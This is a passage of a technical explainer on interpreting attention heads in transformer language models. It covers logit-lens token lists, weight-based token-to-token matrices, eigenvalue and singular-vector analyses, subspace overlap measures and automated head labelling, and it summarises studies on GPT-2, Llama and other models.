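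Katz and Belinkov also checked whether a value vector still reflects the token at its source position by projecting the vector onto the vocabulary and looking up that token's probability. The probability was above chance and higher in later layers. A head that attends to "Japan" therefore often raises the scores of "Japan" itself and related words.

The same method failed for queries and keys. Katz and Belinkov projected these directly, and also after multiplying each query by the head's key matrix and each key by its query matrix, which gives both the size of the residual stream. Either way, the lists of tokens for queries, keys and values had almost nothing in common. One possible reason is that a head matches on one subject and passes on another, for example by having keys about sport and values about the weather. Another is that queries and keys are in a space of their own, since the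 model only uses them to compute attention weights and never adds them to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov did not settle the question, but they thought a few individual examples supported the first explanation.

### From "Japan" to "Tokyo"

Together, these results suggest that each head's attention weights select a few positions, and the value vectors at those positions determine which tokens the head promotes. They also suggest that the heads with the longest output vectors determine most of what the attention layer adds to the residual stream.

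Katz and Belinkov illustrate this with a plot of layer 14 for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" (their released code pairs this prompt with GPT-2 medium). At the input to the attention layer, the logit lens gives "Tokyo" a probability of less than 1 per cent, and after normalisation the most probable token is "London", a capital city in the wrong country. One of the value vectors the layer recalls comes from the position of "Japan", and the list of tokens it promotes closely matches the eventual answer. Of the two heads whose outputs have the largest norms, one has "Yamato", an old name for Japan, as its top token, along with other Japanese concepts, and the other has "cities". After the attention layer adds its output, the probability of "Tokyo" is 25 per cent.

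Neither head has "Tokyo" as its top token, but the sum of their outputs can still promote it. Suppose the two heads contribute these invented scores.

| Token | "Yamato" head | "cities" head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| cities | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Yamato | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Paris | −1 | 3 | 2 |

"Tokyo" ranks second in one head's list and joint second in the other's, but it ranks first in the sum because it is the only token that both heads promote strongly. Labelling each head by its top token would hide this overlap.

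The plot also shows a row of $W_O$ with a large negative coefficient. Its top tokens are unrelated to "Tokyo", and the negative coefficient means that the layer lowers their scores. Without the sign, the list of tokens would suggest that the layer raises them.

In a simpler example, GPT-2 small processes the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of". Across block 8, the probability of "Argentina" rises from less than 1 per cent at the input to about 63 per cent at the output. Head 11 has the longest output vector of the block's heads, and the top token for that vector is "Argentina". The head attends most to "Aires", where the value vector's top four tokens are "Aires", "Argentine", "Argent" and "Argentina". Here, one value vector and one head link "Aires" to the answer.

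In both examples, the labels fit a plausible account of how the model reaches the answer. But Katz and Belinkov did not test whether removing the "Yamato" head, or the value vector from "Japan", would lower the probability of "Tokyo".

### The flow graph

The examples come from an interactive plot that Katz and Belinkov developed to follow a prediction through the model without reading tables of numbers. The plot shows one run of the model as a graph. Each node is a vector or a small group of vectors, such as a layer's input, that input after normalisation, a query, a key, a value vector, a head, or a row of a weight matrix. An edge joins two nodes when the model computes one from the other.

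Even for GPT-2 small, the full graph has many thousands of nodes, too many to read, so the program scores the edges and keeps the strongest. Where the model multiplies a vector by a coefficient, such as an attention weight or the activation of a feed-forward neuron, the score is that coefficient. Where it adds a vector to a sum, the score is the vector's length. The pruned graph keeps all the heads, but only the keys and value vectors with the highest attention weights, the rows of $W_O$ with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and the feed-forward neurons with the highest and lowest activations. The program also removes any node that has lost all its edges.

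Each remaining node is labelled with its top projected token. Its colour depends on how highly it ranks a target token, normally the model's prediction, and the width of an edge is proportional to its score. Hovering over a node shows its top tokens and the target's rank and probability. A user can trace a prediction by finding the thickest edge from a head, reading the head's label, and following the edges back to the value vectors and their source positions. The program runs on an ordinary computer. It originally supported the GPT-2 family and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and its documentation lists GPT-Neo and Llama-2-7B as later additions.

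Katz and Belinkov checked the graph on a task that Wang and colleagues had analysed in detail in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues used interventions to find heads that raise the score of "Mary" (name mover heads) and others that lower it. In the graph for the same prompt, Katz and Belinkov identified similar heads from their token lists. The heads that raise the score have "Mary" among their top tokens. A head in layer 10 that lowers the score has "Mary" at the bottom of its list, and Katz and Belinkov used the graph to trace this back to the value vector at the position of "Mary".

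In the same plot, the token list for layer 10's attention output is misleading on its own. The most probable token is "John", and "Mary" is second with about 2 per cent. But when the model adds this output to the residual stream, which already favoured "Mary", the sum gives "Mary" almost 93 per cent. The lens also doesn't show how small the attention output is compared with the residual stream.

This agreement with Wang and colleagues is the best outside evidence for the graph, because they had established the heads' roles by intervening on the model. But it covers only one prompt, on a task where the heads' roles were already known. Katz and Belinkov present the graph as a way to speed up such research, and don't claim it can replace interventions.

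### Layer normalisation and function words

Katz and Belinkov also applied the logit lens just before and after the normalisation that precedes each attention layer. Function words such as "the", "a" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. In layer 15, the top ten tokens of the average residual stream included "the", "not", "a" and "India" before normalisation. Afterwards, "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond" had replaced them. Random vectors did not show the same selective change. Katz and Belinkov conclude that normalisation acts as a semantic filter, which brings new tokens into the comparison the attention layer makes.

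The filter is less consistent in other layers. In layer 13, "the" and "not" drop but stay in the top ten. In the last layer, the tokens that lose the most include "English", "India", "Russian" and "German" as well as "the" and "a". "Microsoft" ranked high before normalisation and still gained, so normalisation doesn't simply lower whatever was already probable.

The difference between the lists before and after the earlier normalisation must come from that normalisation's learned weights and bias. The lens applies the model's final normalisation to both vectors, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation again. If the earlier normalisation did only those two things, the lists would be practically identical.

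The finding is harder to interpret because the measured effect depends partly on how GPT-2 stores its parameters. Folding the normalisation weights and bias into the head's query, key and value computations would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The lists before and after normalisation would then match, and the filter would seem to disappear, even though the heads would compute the same queries, keys and values. The heads may still read less about function words, but showing that would require looking at the weights and the head's matrices together.

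In the same experiments, Katz and Belinkov tried the lens without the final normalisation. The tokens with the largest losses were then much stranger, including "Zen", "imperialist" and "Sponsor" in layer 5 and fragments of web code such as "quickShipAvailable" in the last layer. This is a practical reason to include the final normalisation when reading a list of tokens.

### What overlap and size leave out

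The overlap score counts two tokens as the same only if they are the same vocabulary entry. A vector that promotes "Tokyo" and one that promotes " Tokyo" with a leading space may have a score of zero, and so may lists of synonyms. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge this problem, but they decided against human annotators because there were too many vectors and combinations to judge. The score can also be too high, since two lists may share tokens unrelated to the prompt.

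The score also doesn't account for the order of the 50 tokens, the rest of the vocabulary, or the length of either vector, so it can miss a head that mainly lowers the logit of one token.

Ranking heads by length restores some of this missing information, but length does not measure effect on the prediction. Katz and Belinkov found an example in the feed-forward blocks. In each of the last six layers (18 to 23), at least one of the 4,096 neurons is among the 100 most active on more than 85 per cent of prompts. These neurons' rows in the feed-forward matrix are exceptionally long but project to nearly flat distributions over the vocabulary. At least one of these neurons in each layer promotes function words, which would be wrong answers on these prompts. Katz and Belinkov suggest that these neurons act as a kind of constant bias and hardly alter the final probabilities.

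That finding raises doubts about the graph's pruning rule, which keeps the neurons with the largest activations on the assumption that they matter most. The rule would keep these neurons on nearly every prompt, and might drop a less active one that determines which of two candidate answers the model gives. Katz and Belinkov warn that the graph could mislead because it leaves out less active neurons. To partly compensate, they shade the edges where vectors are added according to how concentrated the token distribution is.

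The most serious limitation is that the study contains no interventions. If the value vector from "Japan" promotes "Tokyo", the model may be using that vector to answer, or it may get the answer elsewhere, so that changing the vector wouldn't affect the answer. The overlap would be the same in both cases.

### Interventions in newer models

Later studies have tested parts of this account by changing the model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the idea that value vectors carry the information. It studies how a model reassembles a word from its pieces, which requires attention in layer 1 to bring in information from the first piece. Patching the layer's whole attention output closed 53 per cent of the gap between two runs. Patching just three heads closed 39 per cent, more than the 17 per cent from one of them alone plus the 7 per cent from the other two together. Almost all of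 this effect went through the value vectors at one position. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect.

But a list of tokens would have shown little of this. The three heads' outputs had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the word, compared with −0.01 for other heads. Still, the size of the heads' combined projection onto that embedding predicted moderately well whether the model would reassemble the word (a rank correlation of 0.52). The weak alignment in layer 1 fits the low overlap in GPT-2's early layers, and shows that early heads can have a large effect without writing a readable word.

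*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tests whether attention weights are a good guide to what a head contributes, using six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. The models read long texts containing one relevant passage and answer questions that can't be answered by copying the passage's words. In the paper's illustration, the passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes a vector that leaves the score of "Yuki" unchanged. Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but adds 1.3 to the score.

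Their method adds up what the positions in the passage contribute through a head to the correct token's score, then subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text. Unlike the overlap score, this accounts for the size of the contributions. To test the ranking, they replaced the queries of the top heads with average queries, so that these heads no longer attended according to the text. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads reduced the score for agreement with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000. When they instead chose heads by whether the attended token matched the generated one, the best version of that method reduced the score to 0.292.

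A fairer comparison uses the same calculation but with attention weights in place of the contributions. Changing the heads selected this way lowers the score to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B, so many of the important heads can be identified by their attention to the right passage, without any projection. The two methods do about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone does better, with a score of 0.118 after changing 20 heads, compared with 0.369 when using the contributions. Gema and colleagues conclude that including what a head writes mainly makes the selection more reliable across models. This partly supports using attention weights to select value vectors in GPT-2, though their results are about selecting heads, not value vectors within a head.

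Changing the heads that raised the correct token's score mostly from positions outside the passage left performance near its original level, even though these heads made equally large contributions. A large contribution to the correct token's score is therefore not enough to show that the model relies on a head. The method was better at finding a useful group of heads than at ranking them. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten according to activation patching.

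In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of what a head's top tokens mean. They ran Mistral-7B on general-knowledge questions and selected the heads whose outputs gave country names the highest average logit-lens scores. They then reversed the sign of these heads' outputs. The model got worse at questions whose answer is a country, but its performance on other questions fell just as much. The heads were therefore important for answering questions, but not specifically for producing country names.

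Selecting heads by a different method gave more specific results. The method finds the token directions that together explain most of the variation in a head's output over many prompts. Reversing eight heads chosen this way, 0.8 per cent of the total, clearly reduced performance on country questions, while performance on the others declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens is equivalent to a single step of this procedure on a single example. The ordinary lists may therefore fall short partly because they use too little of the head's output and too few prompts, rather than because the vocabulary is unsuitable for interpreting heads.

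Some heads matter even though they have no readable list of promoted tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, by how much they contribute to the answer. It then projected the top five heads for each example to tokens. Most gave tokens related to the answer, but some influential heads did not. Ablating heads one at a time made no significant difference for most images, which suggests that the information reaches the answer through several heads at once.

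## What do a head's weights show without running the model?

Multiplying a head's weights by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of the tokens the head would promote for each token it might attend to, without running the model. The table is the same for every text because the weights are fixed, whereas a head's token list on a prompt describes only that prompt.

### The token-to-token matrix

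On a prompt, source position $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_OU$ to a head's scores. To remove the prompt, leave out the attention weight, which only scales the contribution, and replace $x_j$ with the embedding $e_s$ of some vocabulary token $s$. Doing this for every token at once gives

$$M = E\,W_VW_O\,U$$

Row $s$ of $M$ holds the scores the head would write if it gave all its attention to token $s$ and the residual stream there contained only the token's embedding. If the value vector (2, 0) for "Japan" in the earlier toy example came only from the word's embedding, the row for "Japan" would be 3 for "Tokyo", 0 for "city" and −1 for both "Paris" and "the". Multiplying the 3 by the attention weight of 0.7 gives the 2.1 in the table.

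For GPT-2, each head's $M$ has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion entries, which take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. We don't need to store $M$, because it is the product of $EW_V$, which has 64 columns, and $W_OU$, which has 64 rows. These two matrices hold 6.4 million numbers in total, and multiplying one row of $EW_V$ by $W_OU$ gives the corresponding row of $M$.

For the same reason, $M$ has rank at most 64, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 lists of scores. A head that raised only the score of each token it attended to, for every token in the vocabulary, would need a matrix of rank 50,257. A real head that copies most of the vocabulary therefore has to change the scores of other tokens too.

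### Patterns in one-layer models

In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, the residual stream before the layer contains only embeddings and position information. $M$ is then an accurate description of a head, apart from position and normalisation. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models of this kind. Writing $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, the logits at position $i$ are

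$$\text{logits}_i = e_{t_i}U + \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,M_{t_j}$$

where $M_{t_j}$ is the row for that token. The first term depends only on the current token and helps with common pairs of words, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds patterns of the form "source ... destination, output". When the current token is the destination and the head attends back to the source, the head raises or lowers the output. A second matrix, $EW_QW_K^\top E^\top$, gives the attention score for each pair of destination and source tokens, leaving out position. By searching both matrices for large entries, Elhage and colleagues found patterns like these:

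| Source | Destination | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | Completes a name that the tokenizer split |
| "lambda" | a backslash | "lambda" | Writes a symbol in LaTeX |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | Begins "Knesset", Israel's parliament |
| "keep" | "in" | "mind" | Completes a phrase |

Most heads in these models use a large part of their capacity for copying. They raise the probability of the token they attend to and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. They attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next.

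The tables also explain why a head that helps predict correct phrases can promote wrong ones too. A head's contribution is an attention weight, which depends on the destination and the source, times an entry of $M$, which depends on the source and the output. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the row for "keep" has 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". If the head attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 from "in", it adds 1.8 to "mind" and 1.2 to "bay". If it attends with weight 0.5 from "at", it adds 1.5 and 1.0. The head helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". No choice of attention weights lets it favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors but think the benefit to the model probably still outweighs them.

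Even in these small models, individual entries are easy to misread. An entry can be zero because another head already has the same effect, and attention scores for different destination tokens aren't directly comparable. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where every weight has a meaning but there are too many to keep in mind.

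### Testing for copying

To avoid reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether a head copies, and settled on the eigenvalues of $M$. Let $u$ be a row vector that represents a mixture of tokens. It is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if

$$uM = \lambda u$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the scores of that same mixture. Eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries, so one might have positive entries for singular words and negative entries for plural words. Attending to either group would then raise that group's scores and lower the other's. At most 64 eigenvalues are nonzero, and they are quick to compute because they are also the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_OUEW_V$.

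A random matrix should have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of its 12 heads were significantly copying, which agreed with Elhage and colleagues' inspection of the weights.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, though. Consider an invented vocabulary with only two tokens, "red" and "blue", and a head with

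$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are positive, but when this head attends to "red", it lowers "red" by 1 and raises "blue" by 3. It promotes "blue" whichever token it attends to. This is possible because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are only 11 degrees apart. If they were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowers its own score. The eigenvalues still reflect something, since attending to "red" lowers "red" less than attending to "blue" does. Elhage and colleagues describe matrices with positive eigenvalues as copying "on average".

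A more direct check is the diagonal of $M$, which shows how each token affects its own score. Another is to count how often a token's own score is the one it raises most, or among the few it raises most. The diagonal entries have the same sum as the eigenvalues, so these measures are related, and in the one-layer models they all indicated copying. Elhage and colleagues didn't consider any of them a complete definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. That seems like copying too, even though the head doesn't reproduce a particular token.

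"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current position, and suggests that they may delete information from the residual stream. In two-layer models, copying becomes more useful when an earlier head helps determine where a later head attends. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, work this way.

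### From toy models to GPT-2

In a deeper model, $M$ still describes only one route, from a token's embedding directly to the head and then directly to the logits. But a head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that also contains the output of all the earlier layers. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to include everything the head reads, by converting the residual stream into token scores and back.

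Let $U'$ be a matrix that undoes the unembedding, so that $UU' = I$. Leaving out normalisation and biases,

$$xW_VW_OU = (xU)\,(U'W_VW_OU)$$

The first factor on the right, $xU$, is a simple version of the logit lens applied to the head's input. The second factor turns these token scores into new token scores. The equation is exact for any residual stream vector, not only embeddings.

Many matrices satisfy $UU' = I$, and the usual choice would be the pseudo-inverse. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of $U$ instead, although it doesn't satisfy the equation exactly. People read only the top of a list of 50,000 scores, so they wanted a conversion that works when most of the list is missing. To test this, they computed dot products between pairs of 300 random vectors, then recomputed them in token space from only the 1,000 largest scores in each list. The agreement, measured as a cosine similarity,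 was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse.

For vectors taken from GPT-2 medium's own residual stream, the transpose and the pseudo-inverse did about equally well on short lists. The pseudo-inverse did better when the lists included most of the vocabulary, as expected, since it is exact for the full list. In GPT-2 large, it also did better at most list lengths, but erratically, and Dar and colleagues still recommended the transpose, which is more predictable.

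In GPT-2, $U^\top = E$, so setting $U' = U^\top$ turns $U'W_VW_OU$ into $EW_VW_OU$, which is the same matrix $M$ as for a one-layer model. The justification now also applies, at least roughly, to whatever else is in the residual stream. In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, $E$ and $U^\top$ give different tables.

Dar and colleagues examined the 50 largest entries for some of the heads in GPT-2 medium. Head 7 in layer 21 links parts of names, such as "Marsh" and "Marshall" or "Tan" and "Tanner". Head 13 in layer 19 links a word's first letter with its last token, such as "G" with "vernment" and "W" with "nesday". Head 9 in layer 20 links prepositions with words that complete a phrase, such as "on" with "behalf" and "under" with "regime". The researchers chose the heads by hand from the model's 384, so these examples show that readable heads exist but not how common they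 are.

### Testing the parts of a head

For a more systematic test, Dar and colleagues split each head into 64 parts, which they call subheads. With $c_m$ for column $m$ of $W_V$ and $r_m$ for row $m$ of $W_O$,

$$W_VW_O = \sum_{m=1}^{64} c_m r_m$$

Each part measures how much of $c_m$ its input contains and writes that amount of $r_m$. Both vectors have as many entries as the residual stream, so we can convert each into a list of tokens.

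If the vocabulary is a good way to read these weights, the list of tokens a part reads should be related to the list it writes. Dar and colleagues took the top 100 tokens from each list and divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. Two lists that share 20 tokens would score $20/180$, or 0.11. In GPT-2 medium, the two lists from the same part overlapped more than pairs shuffled within the same layer. A copying head would naturally show such a relation, but the test doesn't distinguish copying from other relations.

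In another test, Dar and colleagues compared the weights with what GPT-2 medium does on 60 film reviews. At each position and layer, they picked the parts with the largest coefficients and checked how many of the residual stream's top 100 tokens appeared in at least one of those parts' lists. The lists covered more of these tokens than of the top 100 for a residual stream vector sampled at random from the same data. Unlike random vectors, this baseline accounts for tokens that rank high on most texts. The result is still a correlation, and they describe the match as holding "at least to some extent".

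In one experiment, the top three layers of GPT-2 small were fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the changes in their weights were converted into tokens. The changes in $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ often gave words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Surprisingly, the changes in $W_O$ didn't, although $W_O$ is the matrix that writes to the residual stream. In this case, converting the weights into tokens revealed more about what the heads had learned to look for than about what they had learned to write.

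Dar and colleagues also tried to use the vocabulary as a common space for different models. They converted GPT-2 medium's residual stream into token scores, and then into input for the last three layers of a GPT-2 small they had fine-tuned on the reviews. Most attempts failed, but three of 11 reached about 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent, so some information survives the conversion.

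### Why raw embeddings are a poor input

In GPT-2 small, a token's raw embedding is a poor substitute for what later heads read, even when they need only the token's identity. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single head in that model, removed the embedding from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward block. Average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token more probability, so the model predicted very slightly better without the embedding. Later layers must therefore get most of their information about the current token from what the first layer has written.

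One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an embedding left in the residual stream pushes the final prediction towards the current token and tokens with similar embeddings, which are rarely correct next tokens.

The usual remedy is to pass each embedding through the first feed-forward block before it reaches the head. Row $s$ of the table becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}_1(\mathrm{LN}(e_s))\,W_VW_O\,U$$

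The first feed-forward block's output for a token's embedding depends only on the token and the weights, because computing it involves no attention. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses this output to test for succession, where a head raises the logit of "2" in response to "1", or of "May" in response to "April".

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) uses a variant that starts from real prompts. The method takes the residual stream at the last token after the first feed-forward block, multiplies it by a head's OV matrix, and converts the result into token scores. The head scores a point whenever the expected token is among the top five. This residual stream also contains the output of the first attention layer, which can carry information from other tokens in the prompt, so the head's score doesn't depend only on the weights.

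The correction made results worse for Llama-3.1 70B, so *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which uses such tables to label heads automatically, applied it only to the other models. The correction also covers only the first layer. If the middle layers add the fact that Tokyo is the capital to the residual stream at "Japan", a table that starts from the word "Japan" won't include that fact.

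These tables also don't show whether a head will attend to the right token. In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a head whose OV matrix can turn an object into its category, such as "apple" into "fruit", but whose QK matrix doesn't reliably direct attention to the object in the text. They report seeing such cases systematically in a preliminary study. In an ordinary transformer, a head like this could contribute little on real text even if its table looks excellent. The architecture they propose addresses this by letting heads use one another's attention weights.

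### Singular vectors

The split into subheads is partly arbitrary, since different choices of $W_V$ and $W_O$ can give the same OV matrix but different subheads, with different token lists. The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem because it depends only on the OV matrix itself:

$$W_VW_O = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\, a_m^\top b_m$$

The $a_m$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so are the $b_m$. The singular values $\sigma_m$ are never negative and are in descending order. For an input $x$, the head writes

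$$xW_VW_O = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_m\,(x \cdot a_m)\,b_m$$

so $a_m$ is a direction the head reads and $b_m$ is the direction it writes in response. Researchers have been reading the output directions as tokens since 2022 by computing $b_mU$ and listing the highest scores. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applied this to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that seem to favour a memorised fact over a false statement in the prompt. The method takes little computing and reduces a head to a few lists, one for each of its largest singular values.

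The sign of each list is arbitrary. Replacing $a_m$ with $-a_m$ and $b_m$ with $-b_m$ leaves the sum unchanged, so the software may return the same direction with "fire" at the top and "ice" at the bottom, or the other way round. Which end the head promotes depends on the sign of $x \cdot a_m$, which varies with the input, so both ends of the list need to be read. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two signs as separate features. Counting both signs, the top three singular vectors of each head's four weight matrices give 12,288 features in a model with 512 heads.

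Listing only the output tokens also hides which inputs produce them. Suppose the top tokens for $b_1$ are capital cities. The head might write this direction when it reads the name of a country, or when it reads the name of another city. The list for $b_1$ is the same in both cases, and only $a_1$ differs. A single pair also always writes along the same line, in one direction or its reverse. It could raise the scores of capital cities in general after the name of any country, or even raise "Tokyo" after "Japan" and "Paris" after "France" if the two cities were at opposite ends of its list. But several pairs have to combine to put the right capital at the top for each of three or more countries.

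*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the direction a head reads together with the direction it writes. It studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and examines the five pairs of directions with the largest singular values in various heads. In many heads, the two directions in a pair have closely related meanings, and the pairs within a head often share a theme. In one head that handles letters, for example, different singular vectors stand for "C", "M" and "S". Because CLIP is trained on images and text, these results don't show how often the same is true of GPT-style models. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* studies the input side by searching 5 million tokens of text for the passages that activate each direction most, which requires running the model.

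A direction with a large singular value may not matter, because the decomposition gives equal weight to every direction of the residual stream, including those that rarely occur in practice. If two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix their directions and greatly alter both token lists while barely affecting the head's behavior. Even so, some researchers now use these directions instead of whole heads as their basic units of analysis, as in *Beyond Components*.

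### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, don't split the head at all. A head's output matrix can only write vectors within a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from such a subspace. If the subspace one head writes to overlaps with a subspace that a later head reads from, the first head can pass information to the second. The Projection Kernel measures this overlap as

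$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_m$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the angles between the best-aligned directions of the two subspaces. The result is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about $64^2/768$, or 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the Projection Kernel with an earlier measure from Elhage and colleagues, the Composition Score, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with each measure and checked whether 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the task in which the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", came near the top. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. The Projection Kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M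 and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

The Projection Kernel's advantage is mainly in predicting where later heads attend. For links from one head's output to a later head's values, which determine what the later head passes on, it scored 0.289 in GPT-2 small, while another standard similarity measure scored 0.428. The benchmark also covers essentially one task, so a head that matters for another task counts as a mistake.

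The analysis found that head 7 in layer 4 overlaps strongly with many other heads. Its value matrix reads from the subspace that earlier heads write to, and later heads' keys read from the subspace it writes to. In this head, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the head may relay information to later layers. But the residual stream already carries information forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much this head adds.

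They also read each head's subspace through the vocabulary. Each token gets the score

$$\left\lVert P\,\frac{u_t - \bar u}{\lVert u_t - \bar u\rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector, $\bar u$ is the average over the vocabulary, and $P$ projects onto the subspace of the head's output matrix, after the final layer normalisation has been applied to that matrix. The score is 1 if the token's direction lies entirely within the subspace, and about 0.29 for a random direction. Because of the division, tokens with long unembedding vectors don't have an advantage.

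In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, many of these lists are readable. The list for head 4 in layer 9 has personal pronouns at the top, and the list for head 5 in layer 8 has punctuation such as "?" and "!". Lists from the early layers are harder to interpret. Because the score is a length and has no sign, it shows that a head could write in a token's direction but doesn't show whether the head would raise or lower that token's logit.

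Head 6 in layer 10 has many political words at the top of its list, but on the Mary-and-John task it is known as a backup for the heads that supply the name. To find out what such heads promote in practice, Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged the token probabilities from each head's output over a large collection of web text. They learned little from the averages because most of the text had nothing to do with the tokens on a head's list.

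## Can all the heads in a model be labelled automatically?

Researchers found most of the readable heads described so far by picking examples by hand or searching for one kind of head at a time. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, by Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva (December 2024, revised June 2025), presents MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), which applies the token-to-token matrix $M$ to every head in a model. Researchers can start from a known relation, such as country to capital, and look for the heads that implement it, or start from a head and look for a pattern in its largest effects. Neither approach requires training anything or running the model on text.

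### Scoring heads on known pairs

A relation $R$ is a set $D_R$ of token pairs $(s, t)$, such as ("France", "Paris") and ("Egypt", "Cairo"). A head's relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among the $k$ highest entries in the source's row of $M$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\left|\{(s,t) \in D_R : t \in T_k(M_s)\}\right|}{|D_R|}$$

Here $M_s$ is the row for $s$, and $T_k(M_s)$ is the set of its top $k$ tokens. If the capital is in the top ten for 8 of 32 countries, the score is 0.25. Elhelo and Geva use $-M_s$, which ranks the row's lowest entries first, to find heads that lower the target's score.

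The datasets covered 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (word to first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation (English to Spanish). Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, and a relation needed more than 30 such pairs in a model's vocabulary. Only Llama-3.1's vocabulary had enough pairs for translation. The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

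$k$ is 10 for most relations and 1 for copying and name copying. Elhelo and Geva raised these values to 25 and 3 for Llama-3.1, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways to write the same word, such as "agua" and "Wasser" for "water".

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15 per cent, which for country to capital in Pythia means 5 of 32 pairs. To check that this threshold isn't too lenient, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same average and spread as each layer's real OV matrices. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

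So the scores aren't due to chance, but a head could still pass without matching countries to their capitals. A head with the same five capitals in its top ten for every country would get 5 of the 32 pairs right, and one with the same ten capitals would score 31 per cent. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 97 per cent, so it must distinguish between countries, but passing the threshold doesn't show that weaker heads do. The problem is worse for nouns and pronouns, where a head with "he", "she", "it" and "they" in the top ten of every row would score close to 100 per cent. Scoring the heads again with shuffled pairs would show how many pass in this way.

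*antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a LessWrong post about a single relation, uses a measure that largely avoids this problem. The measure compares scores only among the words in the post's dataset and counts the rows in which the correct antonym scores highest. A head that always gave the same word the highest score would get about one row right.

A head that promotes words similar to the one it attends to could also be mistaken for one that implements several relations, since "Tokyo" and "Japanese" are both related to "Japan". Elhelo and Geva used the random matrices partly to check for this, but a random matrix removes any similarity between its input and output, so a matrix that copied its input unchanged would be a harder baseline.

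### Comparing the scores with actual outputs

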